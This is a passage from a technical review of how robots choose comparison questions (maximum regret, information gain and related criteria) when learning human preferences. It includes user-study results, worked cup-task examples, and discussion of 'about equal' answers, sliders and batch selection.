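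None of this tests whether the learned weights still work when the scene changes. Bıyık and colleagues did test this in their 2020 article, which reports the 2019 participants again and adds a separate study with 15 people. The robot arm had to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying close to the table. Each person trained it in two ways:

- with five demonstrations, steering the arm from a keyboard
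- with one demonstration and 15 questions chosen by volume removal.

The participants then watched the real arm do the task in a different scene from the one used for training. They thought the robot trained with questions did the task better, and they would rather use that method again (p < 0.05 for both).

The robot trained only on demonstrations often didn't try to reach the goal. Its learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the block. In one of the test scenes, the block was closer to the robot, and the penalty for going near it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal. Nobody would have noticed this mistake in the training scene.

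A robot that chooses questions by maximum regret could make the same kind of mistake, because it calculates regret only for the scene it is asking about. The drink-serving studies did not test maximum regret, and they would not have exposed this weakness if they had, because participants saw only trajectories from the original 120.

### What people notice while they teach

The 15 people in the 2020 study did not find the method with questions easier than demonstrations (p = 0.297), although many struggled with the keyboard. Several complained about waiting about 45 seconds before each question, and one found it hard to tell what the questions were about. Maximum regret would avoid most of this wait if the designer planned the trajectories in advance.

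Choosing questions by information gain has also become faster. In *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025), choosing one set of trajectories this way took 0.4 seconds with 4 features and 6.3 seconds with 32. A person would hardly notice a delay of 0.4 seconds, but waiting 6.3 seconds for each of 20 questions could become annoying.

Dennler and colleagues studied whether people feel that a robot is learning from them. They asked 14 people to teach a robot arm to hand over a marker, a cup or a spoon, and to teach Blossom, a small tabletop robot, to express happiness, sadness or anger with gestures. The participants ranked three motions at a time and could look at the robot's current best guess at any time.

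Each person taught the robots with three methods: information gain, CMA-ES and CMA-ES-IG. CMA-ES draws motions at random around its current best guess and moves the guess towards the ones the person ranks highest. CMA-ES-IG draws many motions in the same way, sorts them into three groups of similar motions, and shows the person the centre of each group, so that the three options are clearly different.

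| Method | Robot adapted to me (0 to 8) | Ease of use (0 to 8) | Average rank (0 = worst, 2 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

People thought that the robot adapted to them significantly more with CMA-ES-IG than with information gain (p = 0.009), and they ranked information gain last on average, though the two methods did not differ significantly in ease of use. According to Dennler and colleagues, people rated information gain poorly because the motions it shows don't get better, even as the robot learns more. Information gain selects motions that the robot's current estimate scores about equally. As the estimate approaches the person's true weights, these motions also have nearly equal, and often low, rewards for the person.

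**Example**

In the cup task with the slow trajectory S, a person who fits A picks T1 over T3. The robot's next question depends on which of the two criteria it uses, though both use the logistic model.

| Criterion | Next question | Reward for this person |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | S and T3 | 2.7 and 1.0 |
| Maximum regret | T1 and T2 | 9.0 and 6.9 |

The person has just chosen a trajectory worth 9.0 points to them. If the robot chooses its questions by information gain, it next shows them two much worse trajectories, and they could reasonably conclude that it wasn't paying attention.

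Maximum regret should therefore do better than information gain on this point, since it shows only trajectories that are best under hypotheses the robot still considers plausible. But it will still occasionally show a motion the person dislikes, because it may ask about an unlikely hypothesis when the possible loss is large. Unlike CMA-ES-IG, it also doesn't move steadily towards better motions. Ranking maximum regret between the two methods is a guess, and the evidence comes from 14 university students aged 19 to 32. People with limited mobility, who might use such an arm every day, may judge the teaching differently.

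Participants in a pilot for the same study asked to be able to go back to motions they had seen earlier, so Dennler and colleagues added a box where people could keep a favourite. Wilde's thesis had suggested something similar for maximum regret to save computation, and it may also be worth doing for the person's sake.

People also draw conclusions about what the robot knows from the questions it asks. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot that puts away dishes. It already knows where to stack them but not how high to carry them. The most informative question might show one trajectory that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and doesn't stack them at all. A person who sees this question will think that the robot still doesn't understand stacking.

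In an online survey, 50 people watched short series of questions that the researchers chose to show what a robot knew. From the questions alone, participants correctly judged which preferences the robot was unsure about (p < 0.001). A second survey of 50 people found no significant difference between questions that varied one uncertain feature at a time and questions that varied two together.

Habibian and colleagues compared ordinary information gain with a criterion that adds a bonus for questions that reflect what the robot has learned. Ten people taught a real arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects, answering eight questions per task with each method. They were about equally happy with the final behaviour, but they found the questions chosen with the bonus easier to answer, more revealing and better focused (p < 0.01 for each). The tests seem to treat several ratings from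 each person as independent, so the differences are probably less certain than the p-values suggest.

In a follow-up with ten other people, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 questions, they asked the participants what the robot had learned. Those who had answered information-gain questions gave middling scores for everything, including the preferences the robot had learned correctly. With the bonus, people recognised that the robot had learned which shelf to use and where on it to put the cup, but had not learned which cup to pick up (p < 0.001).

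Maximum regret might avoid some of this confusion without a bonus. If every likely hypothesis puts a high weight on stacking, the trajectory the planner returns for each one will stack the dishes. The two trajectories in the question would then differ only in height, and the person would see that the robot understands the rest. This works less well early on, when the likely hypotheses still differ on almost everything, and for features that the planner trades off against each other. A study would have to test whether people read the questions this way.

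### How many people a test would need

The studies above were too small to detect a modest difference between maximum regret and information gain. In the drink-serving study, a gap of 0.6 points in satisfaction between information gain and random questions was only just significant with 18 people. If the true gap is that size, another study of the same size would find a significant difference only about half the time. To have the same chance of detecting a gap half as large, researchers would need about 72 people, four times as many.

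They should also ask for a rating early. In their simulated driving task with ten features, Wilde and colleagues measured relative reward with slider answers as well as three-way choices:

| Slider questions asked | Maximum regret | Information gain | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

After five questions, the lead of maximum regret was twice as large as it was with three-way choices, but it had almost disappeared by the tenth question. In the real drink-serving studies, people rated the result only after ten questions, when such a small difference would have been very hard to notice.

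For a fair comparison, both criteria should choose questions from the same set of planned trajectories. After five questions, each participant could watch the two learned trajectories side by side, without knowing which criterion produced which, in the scene the robot asked about and in a new one. If the set is small, the two robots will often learn the same trajectory. The researchers should count these cases as ties, because asking people to choose between identical motions would only add noise.

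## Questions that teach little or are hard to answer

The maximum-regret score doesn't account for how predictable the answer is, whether the person has already given it, or how different the two trajectories seem to that person. Most bad questions result from one of these omissions. Others result from wrong inputs, such as a missing feature.

### Questions with an almost certain answer

A very large possible loss can push an unlikely hypothesis to the top of the ranking.

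**Example**

Three hypotheses remain, E, F and G, and each has its own best trajectory. The robot loses 1 point if it confuses E with F, 10 if it confuses E with G, and 8 if it confuses F with G. It assumes that 85% of answers are correct.

| Pair | Probabilities | Symmetric regret | Score | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and F | 60%, 36% | 2 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| E and G | 60%, 4% | 20 | **0.48** | 0.07 |
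| F and G | 36%, 4% | 16 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The robot asks about E and G. A person who fits F also prefers E's trajectory to G's, so the robot predicts an 82% chance that the person will choose E's trajectory. When the assumed accuracy is 85%, no answer can be more than 85% predictable, and a designer can recognise this kind of question by how close the prediction is to that limit. If the person chooses G's trajectory, the choice is a mistake four times out of five.

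The robot's expected regret is 0.76 points. Asking about E and F would lower it to 0.48, while asking about E and G would lower it only to 0.73.

There is still a good reason to ask the question. Someone who fits G will lose 8 or 10 points however they answer questions about E and F, and only a question that includes G's trajectory can prevent this. This protection also takes fairly few questions. If the person gives the expected answer, the robot moves on to E and F. If they choose G's trajectory, G's probability rises to 19% and the robot repeats the question. If they choose it again, the probability rises to 57% and the robot uses G's trajectory. Whether this is worth a question depends on how serious a 10-point loss would be.

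To avoid such questions, the designer can set a minimum information gain. The robot goes down its ranking and asks the first question above the minimum. With a minimum of 0.1 bits, it would skip the question about E and G and ask about E and F. The idea comes from the stopping rule by Bıyık and colleagues, which they tested only with questions chosen by information gain. With maximum regret, the robot would compute information gain for only the few top-ranked questions, so the extra computation is small. The designer can exempt questions about losses above a certain size to keep the protection described earlier.

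### The same question again

Suppose the robot in the cup task assumes a fixed accuracy of 0.85 and the person picks T1 over T3. A and B now have a probability of 42.5% each, and C and D have 7.5% each. The pair A and D still scores highest, at 0.51, so the robot asks about T1 and T3 again.

The robot will keep asking the same question for as long as the person picks T1. The answers never distinguish A from B or C from D, so the probabilities within each group stay equal, and A and D always have the largest symmetric regret. The logistic model avoids this repetition here because one answer makes D almost impossible.

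Repeating a question wastes the person's time and can also make the robot overconfident, because the answer model treats each answer as a new, independent judgement. After three votes for T1, the robot gives A and B a total probability of 99.5%. But a person who remembers the first question may just repeat their answer, even if it was a mistake, and the evidence then still supports only 85%. The second vote lowers the calculated expected regret from 0.78 to 0.16, so a robot with a tolerance of 0.5 stops, even though it has learned nothing since the first answer.

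The simplest remedy is to bar questions the person has already answered. In this case, that loses no information in theory, because under the fixed-accuracy model T1 against T2 leads to exactly the same posterior as T1 against T3. The person also has to make a fresh judgement. The program has to bar the pair of trajectories rather than the pair of hypotheses, because if it bars only A and D, the next best pair is B and D, which leads to T1 and T3 again.

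Bıyık and colleagues barred repeated questions in one simulation, where the robot ignored the answer "About Equal". Ignoring the answer left the robot's posterior unchanged, so without the bar it would have asked the same question forever. They did not measure the effect of barring repeats by itself. They also suggest that the cost of a question could include the number of similar questions the person has already seen, which would discourage both repeats and near-duplicates without forbidding them.

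A robot that sets a strict standard for its questions can run out of them. The mobile robot in the 2020 tests had as few as 5 stored trajectories for some journeys. These make only 10 pairs, the same as the number of questions it asked.

### Trajectories the person likes equally

Wilde and colleagues expect maximum-regret questions to be easy because the two rewards differ widely. But the robot calculates those rewards from two hypotheses, and the person's preferences may match neither.

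**Example**

A person gives speed and clearance equal weights of 0.5. T1 and T3 are worth 5 points each to this person, and T2 is worth 6.5. The robot first asks the person to compare T1 and T3, the pair with the largest regret. The person likes them equally and isn't shown T2.

Before this question, the planner would have returned T2, the person's favourite. If the person has to choose between T1 and T3 and picks at random, the robot switches to their pick, which leaves them 1.5 points worse off.

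Later questions may not correct the mistake soon. At an assumed accuracy of 0.85, the robot keeps asking about T1 and T3 until the person has picked T3 once more than T1. If the person answers at random, there is a 25% chance that they will answer ten questions without seeing T2.

People with moderate weights are the most likely to get questions that teach little or are hard to answer, because the question with the largest regret usually compares two extremes. The average accuracy in the simulations does not show these cases.

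The regret score does not reveal this problem, but the designer can check whether the person takes a long time to answer or gives different answers when the robot repeats the question. One remedy is to compare the trajectory the robot would currently use with an alternative. In the example, that means T2 against T1 or T2 against T3, and under the logistic model this person would pick T2 82% of the time in either case. The other remedy is to let the person give a different kind of answer.

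### Letting people answer "about equal"

Bıyık and colleagues extend the logistic model with a third answer. They add a parameter δ, the smallest difference in reward that the person can notice:

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(person picks A) × P(person picks B)

The three probabilities add up to 1. If δ is 0, nobody answers "about equal" and the formula becomes the ordinary logistic model. The simulations used δ = 1.

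**Example**

The robot asks about T1 and T3. The four hypotheses start with 25% each, and δ is 1.

| Hypothesis | Picks T1 | About equal | Picks T3 | Posterior after "about equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| B | 95.3% | 4.1% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| C | 4.7% | 22.2% | 73.1% | 84.0% |
| D | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.3% |

If the person with weights (0.5, 0.5) answers "about equal", the robot nearly rules out both extremes. The mean weight on speed is then 0.45, and the planner returns T2. The robot finds the right trajectory after one answer, although the person has never seen it.

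However, the model predicts that this person answers "about equal" only 46% of the time. The other 54% of the time, they pick T1 or T3 and the robot still switches to the wrong trajectory. With δ = 2, this happens 24% of the time.

In the 2019 simulations, allowing a third answer, "about equal", reduced the number of wrong answers in all four tasks, with both volume removal and information gain. To check whether the third answer helped only by preventing mistakes, Bıyık and colleagues also tested a robot that discarded every "about equal" answer. It learned more slowly in three of the tasks, so the answer itself contains useful information. In the fourth task, a simple mathematical system, the difference was very small.

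In another experiment, the robot didn't know the simulated users' δ. Each user had a different value between 0 and 2, and the robot learned δ together with the weights. It did better when it was told δ, but even when it wasn't, it learned faster than a robot that allowed only two answers.

None of these simulations used maximum regret, and the people in the 2019 study could not answer "about equal". But Wilde and colleagues combined maximum regret with three-way answers in a 2021 driving simulation. They mention that two-way choices did slightly worse, but they don't give separate results for each way of selecting questions.

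The fixed-accuracy model doesn't predict how often people find two trajectories equal, so a designer who uses it has to replace it before adding the third answer. The wording of that answer also matters. Habibian and colleagues use the same formula for "I don't know", but a person may give that answer because they can't see the difference or are confused by the question. The robot would then wrongly conclude that the two rewards are close.

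### Slider answers

A slider lets the person show how much better one trajectory is. In the 2021 model by Wilde and colleagues, a person who makes no mistakes sets it to

slider position = (R(A) − R(B)) / (α × largest difference between any two trajectories)

The slider's position is 0 when the rewards are equal and can't go beyond 1 or −1, which stand for a strong preference. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, describes how readily someone moves the slider to the end. A person with a low α moves it there even for fairly small differences in reward. The robot doesn't know α, so it estimates α together with the weights.

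**Example**

A person who fits B compares T1 and T2, which are worth 7.0 and 6.7 points to them. The largest difference between any two trajectories is 4.0 points, so with α = 1 they set the slider to 0.3 ÷ 4.0 = 0.075. The robot would learn from a simple choice of T1 that the weight on speed is at least 0.67, and from the exact slider position that it is 0.7. If the slider moves in steps of 0.1, the person sets it to 0.1, and the weight must be between about 0.69 and 0.75.

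This question is hard to answer when the person must choose one option, but it is one of the most useful when they can answer with a precise slider.

The proof that a slider never has a larger worst-case error than a choice follows the same reasoning. If the person moves the slider to the end, the difference in reward must be at least α times the largest difference, which is stricter than "A is at least as good as B". If they stop before the end, the weights must satisfy an exact equation, and every solution also satisfies the condition for the choice. The remaining weights are therefore a subset of those that remain after a choice, so their worst-case error can't be larger.

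To represent real people, the model adds random noise to the slider position and rounds the result to the nearest step. In the ten-feature driving simulation with low noise, the slider raised the alignment of maximum regret after 20 questions from 0.67 to 0.76, and its relative reward from 0.97 to 1. Random questions with a slider reached an alignment of 0.75, so the type of answer mattered more for learning the weights than whether questions were chosen by maximum regret or at random. The slider still helped at a higher noise level, though all the methods did worse.

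The evidence from people is weaker for this purpose because they found the slider harder to use than a three-way choice. Their noisy answers also led Wilde and colleagues to suspect that the model is inaccurate. A slider gives the robot more information per question but doesn't make the question easier, so when people struggle to choose, it is better to try offering "about equal" as an answer first.

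### Too many differences, or hardly any

In the user studies by Habibian and colleagues, some participants didn't know which part of a question to focus on. For example, one trajectory might stack the dishes correctly at the wrong height, while the other might carry them at the right height but not stack them. The researchers had expected people to choose based on what mattered more to them, but several said they were confused.

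Maximum regret tends to produce questions that trade one feature against another. Suppose everybody prefers more speed and more clearance, and people disagree only about which matters more. If two trajectories differ in just one feature, everyone prefers the same one, so the other is never optimal. Two trajectories that are each optimal for someone must therefore differ in at least two features, with a gain in one and a loss in another. A question about a single feature is possible only if people disagree about which direction is better, for example if some want the arm high and others want it low.

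Bıyık and colleagues propose a cost that favours questions about mainly one feature:

cost = constant − largest feature difference + second-largest feature difference

In the cup task, T1 and T3 differ by 10 in both speed and clearance, so the two differences cancel and the question's difficulty score equals the constant. The differences are 3 and 6 for T1 and T2, and 7 and 4 for T2 and T3, so both of those questions score 3 lower. By this measure, the question comparing T1 and T3, which maximum regret asks first, is the hardest of the three to interpret. The measure makes sense only if the features are on comparable scales.

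The cost was tested only in simulation, where it helped to decide when to stop, and it has not been shown to make questions easier for people. The survey by Habibian and colleagues that found no difference between varying one feature and varying two used only three features in all, and its participants judged what the robot knew without having to choose. The researchers' working hypothesis is that a robot can vary several features when showing what it has learned but should vary only one when asking for an answer.

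The opposite problem appears late in learning, when the likely hypotheses lead to nearly the same trajectory. This happened several times in the 2020 driving simulation. If the rewards of two trajectories differ by 0.1, the logistic model gives the better one a 52% chance of being chosen, but a robot that assumes answers are 85% accurate treats the choice as far more reliable. It then changes the probability of every hypothesis based on an almost random answer.

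A small symmetric regret for the selected pair, before the robot multiplies it by the probabilities, is a sign that the robot has little left to gain in this scene. The designer can set a minimum for this unweighted regret and let the robot stop when no likely pair reaches it. Identical trajectories get the highest score under volume removal, but their symmetric regret is zero if regret is calculated as a difference, so they never reach the minimum.

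### Asking a varied batch of questions

A robot that prepares several questions at once can easily put similar ones in the same batch. In the cup task, the two highest-scoring pairs at the start are A and D (1.00) and B and D (0.75). Both pairs produce the question comparing T1 with T3, so a batch of two would contain the same question twice.

Bıyık and Sadigh compared four ways of choosing a batch of ten in 2018, using volume removal:

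- **Greedy:** take the ten questions with the highest scores.
- **Medoids:** sort the 200 best questions into ten groups of similar questions and take the most central one in each group.
- **Boundary medoids:** do the same, but only with questions at the outer edge of the 200.
- **Successive elimination:** thin out the 200 pair by pair, as described earlier.

In ten runs on a simple mathematical system, greedy selection learned most slowly and successive elimination fastest. The three varied methods were significantly better than greedy selection (p < 0.05). The differences among the three were less certain, except that successive elimination beat medoids. In the other simulated tasks, the order was often unclear.

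Successive elimination can use maximum-regret scores without any other change. It measures how similar two questions are by the distance between their feature differences. T1 against T2 has the difference (3, −6) and T2 against T3 has (7, −4), so they are the most similar pair among the three cup questions. The robot drops T2 against T3 because its score is lower (0.21 rather than 0.28), and asks T1 against T3 and T1 against T2. The program has to order the trajectories in each question consistently, because T3 against T1 has the opposite difference from T1 against T3 and would look like a very different question.

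When a robot chooses questions in a batch, it can't use the answer to one question to choose the next. If the person fits D, they pick T3 in the first question and T2 in the second, and the robot still can't distinguish C from D. A robot that asked one question at a time would have chosen T2 against T3 as its second question.

The guarantee for volume removal also becomes weaker as batches get larger. To remove 95% of the volume with batches of ten, the robot may need 30 times as many questions as the best sequence, compared with about three times as many when it chooses questions one at a time. This is because the proof treats all but the best question in each batch as useless. The limit is pessimistic, and the simulations did much better.

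Ten people answered 150 questions from these batches in each of two tasks. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for tossing an object into a basket. Most later studies asked only ten or twenty questions. Bıyık and Sadigh suggest starting with small batches and making them larger, since the first few answers matter most.

Batches are less necessary with maximum regret than with volume removal, because the robot can choose each question in well under a second once it has planned the trajectories. Batches are still useful when several people answer in parallel or when someone fills in a questionnaire offline.

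### Questions that show what the robot has learned

A person who can't tell that the robot has learned anything may keep answering useless questions. Habibian and colleagues had ten people teach a robot arm to stack dishes and let them stop when they thought it was ready. The robot usually knew enough after two to four questions. When it chose questions by information gain, participants never felt confident enough to stop, so they answered all twelve. When it also chose questions to show what it had learned, they stopped after about six.

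The method uses a model of how people interpret questions. The robot finds the trajectory it would use under each hypothesis, and calculates the average and standard deviation of every feature over these trajectories. It calculates the same statistics for the two trajectories in a candidate question. The closer the two sets of numbers are, the better the question reflects what the robot has learned. The robot multiplies this closeness by a coefficient λ and adds it to the information gain.

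**Example**

After the person picks T1 over T3, the robot would use T1 with a probability of 85%, and T2 and T3 with 7.5% each.

| | Average speed | Average clearance | Deviation in speed | Deviation in clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the robot would do | 9.0 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| T1 and T2 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| T1 and T3 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The comparison of T1 with T2 is much closer to what the robot would do, with a squared distance of 4.9, compared with 40 for T1 and T3. A person shown T1 and T3 a second time would think the robot had ignored the first answer.

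The bonus would therefore also help reduce repetition, but it has been tested only with information gain. In simulation, the combined method learned as fast as information gain alone. A robot that chose questions only for what they showed the person learned no faster than one that asked at random. Habibian and colleagues recommend starting with λ = 1 and assuming that people remember at least the last three questions. In their simulations, a person who remembered only the latest question never got a better idea of what the robot had learned.

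They also proved that the questions become more revealing over time if the person answers consistently, because less information is left to gain. The same would happen with maximum regret if the regret scores fell, but in a case from section three they rise. The designer would have to put both parts of the score on a common scale, for example by dividing the regret scores by the highest one before each question.

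### Wrong assumptions behind the question

**Missing features.** Suppose a person fits A, but T1 passes over their laptop. No feature measures this, and it makes T1 worth only 0.5 points to them. They pick T3 over T1, T2 over T3 and T2 over T1, so the robot concludes that they fit C. It uses T2, which is the right choice while the laptop is there. When the person puts the laptop away, T1 is worth 9.0 points again, and the robot's choice loses them 2.1 points. To discover the mistake, the designer has to change the scene or ask people for their reasons. According to Habibian and colleagues, earlier researchers have let people explain their answers.

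**Implausible weights.** If the designer allows every combination of weights, some will favor leaving the road. These conflict most strongly with all the sensible ones, so they tend to have the largest regret, and the robot's first questions are about motions that nobody would choose. Tighter limits on the weights prevent this but can exclude real people's preferences. Among the ten drivers studied by Bıyık and Sadigh, one preferred collisions to leaving the road, and another accepted near-misses to keep up speed. Giving strange weights a low starting probability is safer than forbidding them.

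If people often say that they like neither option, the robot may have too few hypotheses about the reward function, and the trajectory they would like best may be missing from the stored set. The designer should then add hypotheses close to the most likely ones and plan a trajectory for each.

**Badly scaled regret.** If the same hypothesis appears in nearly all the top-ranked pairs, one of the scaling problems described earlier may be the cause. The designer can check by looking at the trajectories and judging whether they differ enough to justify the score.

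**Planner errors.** When regret is calculated as a difference, a negative value anywhere in the table means the planner missed the best trajectory for that hypothesis. The robot should replace the planner's trajectory with the better one it has already found for another hypothesis.
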